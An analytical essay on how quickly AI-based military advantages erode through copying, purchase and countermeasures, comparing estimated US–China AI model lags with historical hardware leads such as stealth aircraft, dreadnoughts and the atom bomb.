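# How quickly AI-based military advantages erode through copying and countermeasures

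## The claim that AI advantages are short-lived, and how to test it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, choose targets, steer drones and find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. A common claim is that a military advantage in AI lasts only months before a rival copies the software, downloads something about as good or finds a countermeasure, whereas a lead in hardware, such as a new type of aircraft, can last for decades. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, and it involves commercial products to an unusual degree. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and mostly keep them on their own servers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, run and retrain.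 Training and running either kind takes compute (computing power).

How long a lead lasts matters because some frontier developers argue that democracies should hold a military lead in AI, and that the lead will keep autocracies in check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest case. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that at some level the only answer to autocratic threats is to "match and outclass them militarily". He argued that a coalition of the United States and its allies that achieved predominance in powerful AI could defend itself and contain autocracies. He does not trust nuclear weapons alone to do this, since a sufficiently powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. If AI becomes anything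 like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a system equal to millions of brilliant people working at once, he expects it will probably be the main source of any nation's military power. A nation three years behind could then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes two scenarios for that year. In the one the company favours, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the resulting advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". OpenAI (2024) had made the milder argument that AI with proper safeguards can help democracies "deter adversaries".

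A lead deters less if it will soon disappear, because a government that expects to catch up within the year can put off whatever the lead was meant to discourage. The swordsmen comparison assumes a gap of three years. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead and that better policy might win a lead of 12 to 24 months. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes advanced AI capabilities as tending to "diffuse quickly" and the current American lead in AI for cyber operations as temporary, and recommends using the time to build defences that will outlast the lead.

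### Why the lead might be short

In a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argued that AI advantages are short-lived because of what he calls idea fluidity. Researchers publish their methods and move between countries, and companies release open-weight models that others can inspect and build on, so discoveries made in American laboratories soon spread abroad.

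Dotterrer compares AI with the atom bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because governments can physically deny others enriched uranium and precision machinery. AI also needs scarce inputs, chiefly processors called GPUs. But these are sold commercially around the world and in growing supply, and Dotterrer thinks American attempts to restrict them have been leaky and politically fragile. Both technologies therefore depend on scarce physical inputs, but those for AI are much easier to obtain.

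His evidence is uneven. Submissions on AI to the main open preprint server rose from roughly 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, which shows that there is more to copy but is little evidence of how fast anyone copies it. When the LLaMA model of the American company Meta leaked in March 2023, volunteers took only weeks to produce versions that were compressed, followed instructions or handled more than text. However, they started from the leaked model and did not have to reproduce its training. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a better example. DeepSeek recombined techniques that originated in Western research and, with far less compute than its American competitors had, produced a model that rivalled the best American systems. Other Chinese companies built on its work within months. But R1 is a general-purpose model, and turning such a model into a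 weapon that troops can use also takes time.

Dotterrer argues that if everyone has the ideas, the advantage goes to whoever first turns an available model into a working military system, and that the same capability spreads to adversaries every week a model is in testing. The Pentagon has directed its organisations to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws a similar view from the history of American strategy. In *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay in the July/August issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre (2026) describes how the United States has repeatedly looked for an offset, a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. Early in the Cold War, nuclear weapons were meant to offset the Soviet army in Europe. From the 1970s, semiconductors, computer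 networks and satellites gave the United States a lead in stealth, precision-guided weapons and GPS, and the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed how valuable that lead was. In 2014 the Pentagon began a third attempt, with robotics and AI.

Scharre thinks this one will fail. He says Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The American military used large language models, AI that produces text, to help plan strikes in its 2026 war with Iran, probably their first significant use on a battlefield. Scharre expects China's military to have equally capable models within months, and armed groups everywhere to get access to such tools.

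Scharre adds that AI spreads faster than any military can absorb it, so it matters less who invents a capability than who first adopts it well. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, but it gave naval aviation to the Royal Air Force instead of the navy and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War. Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre concludes that methods decide more wars than equipment does. But if most opponents in the age of tanks and missiles had nearly equal technology, long hardware leads such as the American one in stealth aircraft may have been exceptions, and a short lead in AI would be less of a break with the past than the common claim implies.

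### What is hard to copy

The opposing case is that a model is only part of the advantage, and the easiest part to copy. Compute is harder to acquire. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 per cent as much processing performance in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The company argues that such a gap widens by itself, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its models increasingly help to build their own successors. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes Amodei making an earlier version of this argument in January 2025, when he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since the chip controls it recommends would hold back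 its Chinese competitors. The mechanism is still plausible, and it conflicts with Dotterrer's account, in which each discovery helps everybody, because it implies that a discovery most helps whoever has the compute to exploit it.

Scharre is closer to Anthropic on this point than his pessimism about models would suggest. He likens compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two armies have the same model, the one that can run it for many more analysts, planners and drones at once gets more out of it. Dotterrer is less sure that the American stock of compute will give the United States much of an advantage. The United States has over four thousand data centres to China's roughly four hundred, but China has more than double the electricity-generating capacity and is adding to it fifteen times faster. A ship or forward base under jamming also cannot count on reaching a distant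 data centre, so it needs a model that runs on its own hardware.

Data, skilled people and organisation are harder to count. A rival can download a model but not the records of another military's sensors and operations. Militaries do not always share these records freely even internally; the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires officials who refuse a request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. Dotterrer points out that the engineers who fit a general model to a particular military problem rely on tacit knowledge, much of it specific to one organisation, and that this knowledge does not spread the way a paper does.

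However, the United States does not have a secure hold on any of these assets. The share of top AI researchers at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The US Army trains officers as AI specialists but then promotes them at lower rates than the force as a whole. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to move commercial technology into its armed forces as easily as possible. Dotterrer thinks China's real strength is this system for transferring technology, rather than the quality of its models.

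Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as the advantage. A lead in models may well be measured in months, but neither Dotterrer nor Scharre says that a rival could catch up that quickly in the capacity to run a model on a large scale and reorganise a force around it.

### Three ways to lose an advantage

A rival can copy a capability by building its own version from published methods, from stolen secrets or by distillation. It can also obtain an equivalent on the open market, which may cost nothing if the equivalent is an open-weight AI model. Hardware is available commercially too. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and American-made ones often still contain Chinese parts. Finally, a rival can counter the capability without possessing it, for example by jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

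Distinguishing these ways of losing an advantage is useful because a policy that works against one may be useless against another. Chip controls can slow a competitor that wants to train its own model, but they do not remove a model that is already on the internet, and they do not affect jammers.

Amodei thinks that only a side with comparably powerful AI will be able to defend against powerful AI, so he would not treat countermeasures as a separate question from the balance of power in AI. His claim is about future systems and does not hold for today's drones, which cheap electronics can often defeat.

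### Measuring the window

How long an advantage lasts depends on four durations. The copying lag, L, is the time from when one side first has a capability to when its rival has an equivalent, whether the rival built it or got it on the market. Fielding time is the time from having a capability to having it in use by armed forces, written Fo for one's own side and Fr for the rival. The countermeasure time, C, is the time from the capability's first use until an effective defence against it is in the field. The window of advantage, W, is the period in which one side has the capability in use and the rival can neither match nor counter it.

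Start the clock on the day the leader first has the capability. The leader's forces have it in use at time Fo. The rival has an equivalent at time L and has it in use at L + Fr. The leader is therefore alone with the capability for L + Fr − Fo, unless a countermeasure arrives sooner, which happens C after first use. This gives

W = min(L + Fr − Fo, C)

and there is no window at all if the result is zero or less.

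In a hypothetical case, the rival needs 7 months to match the capability, both sides take 12 months to field it, and nobody finds a countermeasure in that time. The window is 7 + 12 − 12 = 7 months. If the leader instead takes 18 months to field it, the window shrinks to 7 + 12 − 18 = 1 month, even though the rival copies no faster. If the leader takes 12 months but the rival finds an effective defence 3 months after first use, the window is 3 months, however much longer copying takes.

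As long as no countermeasure cuts the window short, fielding a capability a month sooner lengthens the window exactly as much as adding a month to the rival's copying lag. This is Dotterrer and Scharre's argument expressed as arithmetic. If the Pentagon's thirty-day rule brought Fo down to 1 month, the window in the first example would grow from 7 months to 18. That estimate is probably too generous, because connecting a model to a military network falls far short of changing how a force fights. The rival's fielding speed matters just as much. Anthropic has written that a regime in control of a new AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years". With Fr at 1 month and Fo still at 12, the result is 7 + 1 − 12, or minus 4, which means the rival has the capability in use four months before the side that had it first.

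The formula also assumes that the rival starts fielding only after it has matched the capability, which can overstate how long the leader's advantage lasts. A rival can build the networks and train the staff around an older model, then swap in the better one when it comes. If it did 5 of its 12 months of fielding work in advance, the first window would fall from 7 months to 2.

W also does not measure how large an advantage is. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the compute counts as having caught up, though Anthropic and Scharre would deny that it has. And W describes only one capability at a time. A country whose developers release something stronger every few months may gain a new lead as each old one ends, and so stay ahead for years. At best, Scharre expects something like this, with the United States holding a small lead in a constant race.

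## Stealth aircraft: a hardware advantage that lasted decades

A stealth aircraft's shape and surface reflect very little of a radar's signal back to it, so an enemy detects the aircraft late or not at all. The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China did so in 2017. People who call AI advantages short-lived are usually contrasting them with a gap like this, so it matters how long the gap really was and what caused it.

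Stealth aircraft were part of the second American offset. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, described its history in a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. He thought the West could not afford that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear forces, and the threat to use nuclear weapons against an invading army was no longer believable. The Pentagon then turned to the precision-guided weapons, networks and stealth aircraft of the second offset. Work estimated that both offsets lasted for decades, the second for nearly four.

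### How long the lead lasted

Lockheed's F-117 was the first stealth aircraft to enter service. Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)*, a US Air Force fact sheet, dates the production decision to 1978 and the first test flight to 18 June 1981. The first unit was ready for operations in October 1983, and two F-117s attacked targets in Panama in December 1989, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. By then the Pentagon had announced the aircraft, in November 1988, though it was not shown publicly until April 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117s flew about 1,300 sorties and scored direct hits on 1,600 high-value targets. Air defences in Serbia shot one down in 1999.

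The F-22, an American stealth fighter meant mainly for combat against other aircraft, entered service in 2005. China was testing its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2010 and commissioned it in autumn 2017. The best source for these later dates is Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019).

The length of the lead depends heavily on which of these dates one picks.

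| Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First F-117 flight, June 1981 | J-20 in tests, 2010 | about 29 years |
| F-117 in service, October 1983 | J-20 in service, autumn 2017 | about 34 years |
| F-117 made public, November 1988 | J-20 in service, autumn 2017 | about 29 years |
| F-117 in the Gulf War, early 1991 | J-20 in service, autumn 2017 | nearly 27 years |
| F-22 in service, 2005 | J-20 in service, autumn 2017 | about 12 years |

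The first two rows fit the formula for the window of advantage. If each side had the capability once its aircraft was flying, the copying lag is about 29 years. The United States then took two years to field the F-117 and China took seven to field the J-20, so the window is 29 + 7 − 2 = 34 years, unless a countermeasure ended it sooner. The loss over Serbia hardly counts as a countermeasure, because it came more than nine years after the F-117's first combat mission and bringing down a single aircraft is far from a dependable defence.

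However, the 34-year figure overstates how hard stealth was to copy. The aircraft was secret for the first five years, and China began work on a stealth fighter only in the late 1990s, about fifteen years into the period. The Pentagon's main concern had been the Soviet Union, which never matched American military technology, as CNAS (2019), the think tank where Scharre works, points out. The F-117 was also a different kind of aircraft from the J-20, since it attacked targets on the ground.

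The F-22 is the fairer comparison, and China's J-20 entered service 12 years after it. That gap is mostly due to China starting roughly 12 years later, since both aircraft took about twenty years from the start of the project to entry into service. The later start doesn't explain why China went no faster, even though it could study an existing aircraft and had stolen a great deal of information about it. The J-20 also may not be equivalent to the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged in early 2019 that it was still inferior, in which case the lag had already passed 13 years and was still growing.

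### Why stolen designs were not enough

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leader's research for free, avoid its mistakes and spend the savings on overtaking it. Gilli and Gilli respond that this works only if the follower's industry can use foreign designs and the leader's know-how can spread to other countries. Both conditions held around 1900, but Gilli and Gilli argue that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined both.

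A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. In most of those pairs, the two parts are never near each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that matter. Software adds to the difficulty. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35, a later American stealth fighter, has 5.6 million.

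This complexity makes foreign designs harder to use. During the First World War, carmakers could build aircraft and tanks with their existing machines and workers, and Rolls-Royce was delivering an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Military manufacturing has since become more specialised. Three screw heads that stand less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. During the Cold War, a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut such propellers.

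Know-how is also harder to transfer, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people learned it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A blueprint, for example, shows which part the engineers chose, but seldom which alternatives they tried first or what went wrong with them.

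Even the country that first developed such knowledge can lose it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States tried to make more of a material called Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It succeeded after spending ten years and more than $90 million. The F-22 is a milder case. The United States stopped production in 2011, and when the air force looked into restarting it in 2017, the estimated cost was $10 billion, not including the aircraft themselves.

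Finally, no single person knows how to build a whole stealth aircraft any more. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a project that large could explain only a small part of it. Gilli and Gilli call the knowledge organisational because the rest lies in the company's routines and in its employees knowing whom to ask.

China is a hard test for this argument because it had so much access to foreign technology. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also got hold of the F-117 that came down in Serbia, hired former employees of Western aerospace companies, and bought Russian fighters and assembled them under licence. Israel helped it with radar and flight electronics.

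Engines still held the J-20 back. The prototypes flew with underpowered Russian engines, and the first J-20s in service had older Chinese engines that, unlike the F-22's, could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. The engine China intended for the aircraft exploded in a ground test in 2015, although China had spent about $22 billion on developing combat-aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015. Older designs had engine problems too. After China broke off its licence agreement for the Russian Su-27 and built its own version, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original. In 2016 China bought 24 upgraded Russian fighters derived from the Su-27.

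Copying did not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 costs $143 million. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. That is still a modest saving for an aircraft that has weaker engines and is more visible from the sides and rear.

The evidence on engines is detailed and matches what other analysts had expected. *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a 2011 study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, had named engines, electronics and systems integration as the hurdles the J-20 would face. The evidence on software is weaker. Little is publicly known about how well the J-20 combines data from its sensors, so Gilli and Gilli use Chinese press reports of trouble with its simpler flight-control software to infer that it does this poorly. Some of their other evidence comes from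 anonymous sources. Their evidence also ends in early 2019, little more than a year after the J-20 entered service, so it cannot show how good the aircraft has since become.

A more recent article, Asia Times' *The Myth of Russia and China's Peer Stealth Threat* (2025), argues that China cannot know how good the J-20 is because, unlike the United States, it has no combat-proven stealth designs of its own to test its radars and aircraft against. The article accepts that Chinese engineers have given their aircraft a small radar signature, which they can measure. The lack of testing is a reason for Chinese commanders to be less confident in the J-20, but only weak evidence that it is inferior, since an untested aircraft may still work well.

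Gilli and Gilli's article criticises Michael Horowitz, among others, who had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that military technology could become "increasingly 'lootable'" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal in autumn 2019 (*Correspondence*), and the Gillis answered them there. Horowitz's earlier point about commercial products matters most for AI. Gilli and Gilli's main evidence concerns jet engines and stealth coatings, which have few civilian equivalents, so it is much weaker evidence about a technology that commercial companies develop first and armed forces adopt later.

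Gilli and Gilli accept that a countermeasure, such as a better air-defence system, can cancel an advantage, but they argue that it only denies the enemy the benefit. A state that wants to control the air itself still needs fighters, but one that only wants to stop American aircraft from operating near its coast may not need to match the F-22.

### Hardware leads that ended quickly

Stealth is poor evidence about hardware in general, because at least two other hardware leads vanished within a few years. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that was faster and better armoured than older ones and had the firepower of two or three of them. It made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany's first equivalent, SMS Nassau, entered service in 1909. Gilli and Gilli, who contrast this case with China, estimate that Germany needed three to five years to copy the design.

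Germany managed this despite resistance within its own navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval build-up, opposed more capable battleships because their cost threatened his support at home, and he obstructed research on turbines. German yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept to outdated designs until late 1905. Yet by 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot almost equally well, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hitting.

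Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity explains why Germany could build dreadnoughts after 1906 with its existing steel, chemical and engineering industries, while China could not build an F-22 after 2005 with the industries it had. That is plausible, but two cases cannot prove it. Germany was already among the best in the world at steel and chemicals. When China began the J-20, its experience of building combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference may therefore be due to China starting further behind.

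The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, about as long as Britain's lead in dreadnoughts. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. Soviet spies had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely, so in the 1940s a rival could still save years through espionage.

The American nuclear advantage outlasted the monopoly, though. Eisenhower adopted the first offset strategy in 1953, four years after the Soviet Union got the bomb. The strategy depended on having many more weapons and better means of delivering them, and it remained credible until the Soviet Union drew level in the 1970s. The American lead lasted four years if measured to the first copy, but more than twenty if measured to rough equality.

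The dreadnought, the atom bomb and the F-22 are all hardware, but rivals took about three years, four years and at least twelve years, respectively, to produce something comparable. Whether a weapon is hardware therefore explains little about how long its advantage lasts. Software is not always easy to copy either. Gilli and Gilli attribute most of the delays in advanced weapons to software, and they consider a modern fighter's software harder to reproduce than its airframe or engines.

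Copying is slow when the follower has to recreate the knowledge and specialised factories behind the original. It is much faster when ordinary industry can make the copy, as in Germany in 1906, or when the follower can take the finished product and use it as it is. An F-22's software would be of little use to a country without the aircraft, the radar and the engineers who understood how they fit together. An AI model's parameters, by contrast, are a finished product, ready to run. Training a comparable model from scratch probably takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, as does the work Dotterrer describes of fitting models to military problems. The advanced chips that models run on are more like jet engines, because copying them also requires specialised knowledge and factories.

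### What the planners of the third offset expected

The belief that an AI advantage would be brief predates today's language models. Work, who ran the third offset, voiced it within days of its announcement in November 2014. Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Will Copy 'Offset Strategy' Quickly* reported his view that the previous offset had lasted four decades and the next was unlikely to last as long, because competitors could now steal designs and "duplicate things very fast". At the same conference, Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that an investment in technology used to give 10, 20 or perhaps 30 years of advantage, but no longer did.

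Breaking Defense cited the J-31, a Chinese stealth fighter that looks very much like the F-35, as an example of such fast copying. Gilli and Gilli warn against this kind of evidence. Many observers concluded that China had copied the F-22 because the J-20 resembled it, but the J-20's engines and the details of its stealth design were much worse.

Work had a better reason for expecting AI to spread. In an April 2016 speech in Brussels (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*), he pointed out that government laboratories had developed stealth and precision-guided weapons, whereas nearly all the important new technology was coming from companies that sold it around the world, so any competitor could get it and quickly imitate the leader. He called this a world of "fast followers" and said he was content with it as long as the United States and NATO were the "fast leaders".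 The next month, he said of AI and autonomous systems that "you're not going to have a lasting advantage" (*Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks*, 2016).

The Pentagon therefore planned for a series of short leads. Work said in January 2015 that it would look for technologies it could use within about five years, others to field in the 2020s and research that would produce results in the 2030s, and would keep revising the list. At Brookings' December 2016 event *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition*, he said an offset is mainly about new ways of organising forces and conducting a campaign, not technology alone. He also said Russia and China had reached rough parity in guided weapons and the networks that direct them. By that measure, the advantage from the second offset had largely gone, even though the J-20 was not yet in service.

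In January 2017, Work said in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) that the United States was ahead in AI and in machines that assist people, but that this was "not the 30 to 40-year advantage" it had enjoyed with stealth and guided missiles. He wanted the armed forces to use the lead over the next 10 to 15 years, a much slower timetable than Dotterrer's or Scharre's. His view that military advantages are getting shorter has held up better than his timetable. The preface to *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), a report from a think tank that has Work on its advisory board, states that many innovations "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages".

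Gilli and Gilli predicted in 2019 that countries would have to invest heavily and learn by trial and error to build AI into their weapons, and that imitation would keep getting harder as autonomous systems grew more complex. They left open whether a new industrial revolution might change that. Their prediction and Work's opposite one could both come true, because Work was mostly talking about access to the technology and the Gillis about turning it into usable weapons.

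## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Some researchers expected competitors to get new technology soon after its inventors did. Evaluators can check this fairly directly for frontier AI models by giving two models the same tasks and comparing their release dates. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, whereas China needed at least twelve years to match the F-22. The estimates differ largely because evaluators use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

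### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model can do, so evaluators combine many. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts all models on one scale. The method comes from school testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

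p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so it solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and more of the easier ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that Epoch's version treats each benchmark as a unit and also estimates how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

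To convert scores into a time gap, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score as of each day and finds the last date when the best American score was at most one point higher. The gap is the time since that date. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so Epoch's comparison of open with closed models is a reasonable stand-in for a comparison of Chinese with American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek itself estimated a shorter lag for that model. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes that estimate in the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

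| Source | Period | Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Index of many benchmarks, looking back | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Same index, looser rule for a tie | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Government tests, two of them held out from developers | About 8 months |
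| DeepSeek | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | Developer's own assessment | 3 to 6 months |

Researchers at Stanford University have put the American lead at only 2.7 per cent, based on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. To convert that gap into a length of time, we would need to know how fast the leader's score rises. People comparing two answers may also miss differences that matter on harder work, such as whether a long proof is correct.

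### Why the estimates disagree

The four-month figure looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's other results. In early 2026 the best open models were 8 points behind on average, and according to a later Epoch analysis, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point rise takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these runs, so a model that is probably worse can still qualify. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

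The remaining month probably reflects timing. In Epoch AI's later data, the best score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of 21 points a year. When the leader improves faster, the same gap in points represents fewer months. Six months is the better estimate of the copying lag in that period, because under the looser rule noisier scores alone shorten the measured lag.

The choice of tests matters more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. (DeepSeek's own written estimate of the lag was longer, at three to six months.) On CAISI's tests, V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 90 per cent against 96 on a set of science questions.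 But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

This pattern has two likely causes. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models do this more. Old tests also become so easy that they barely separate good models. When two models both score above 95 per cent, the trailing one seems to have caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

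CAISI's method is also open to criticism. It weights five fields equally, but two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, each rest on one of the nine tests it reported for V4. Those two tests and PortBench, which shares its field with another test, make up half the total weight, and V4 lagged most on these three. Giving them less weight would have produced a shorter lag. Outsiders cannot examine PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from only part of the test. CAISI also capped how much text each model could generate on the longer tasks, and it acknowledges that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which administers the chip controls that a lasting American lead would seem to vindicate.

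In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month figure is credible for unfamiliar and difficult work but probably too long as an average across all uses.

All these estimates look back, asking when the leader stood where the follower stands now. The copying lag L in the formula for the window of advantage looks forward from the day the leader gets a capability to the day the rival matches it. If the follower is G points behind, the leader improves by a points a year and the follower by b, then

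backward gap = G / a years

forward gap = G / b years

The backward and forward gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. If G is 8, a is 21 and b is 14, the backward gap is 4.6 months and the forward gap is 6.9 months.

scaling01 worked out both for July 2026. Looking back, the best Chinese model was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. For the forward gap, the target was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Extending the trends of the two Chinese companies improving fastest, scaling01 expected them to match it in late December, between eight and nine months after the announcement. The margin of error ran from about 6.6 to 12.5 months. This is a forecast, and Mythos's score on Epoch's index was itself an estimate, but it is closer to the question a military planner would ask.

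Unreleased models can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results and warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. scaling01 suggests that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the gap. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they release weights soon after announcing a model, which suggests that they do so less.

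### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights later that month. Several articles treated the gap between Chinese and American models as closed or nearly closed. One of them, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the common view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

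K3 also did well in Moonshot's own results, beating Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June, on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with tools), and that none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. British and American government testers also found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

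K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). It was therefore 5.3 months behind counting from the release of the lower-scoring model, or 4.4 months counting from the higher-scoring one. Under the looser rule that Epoch used for open models, K3 would probably also count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag would then be counted from the next step up, GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released on 23 April, and would be under three months. scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks.

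K3 was a real advance, since the best open-weight models of June had scored about 152. But it arrived when the top score had stopped rising. In Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, and no model released in the next two months scored higher. A follower gains ground during such a pause even if the leader's laboratories are improving as fast as ever. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

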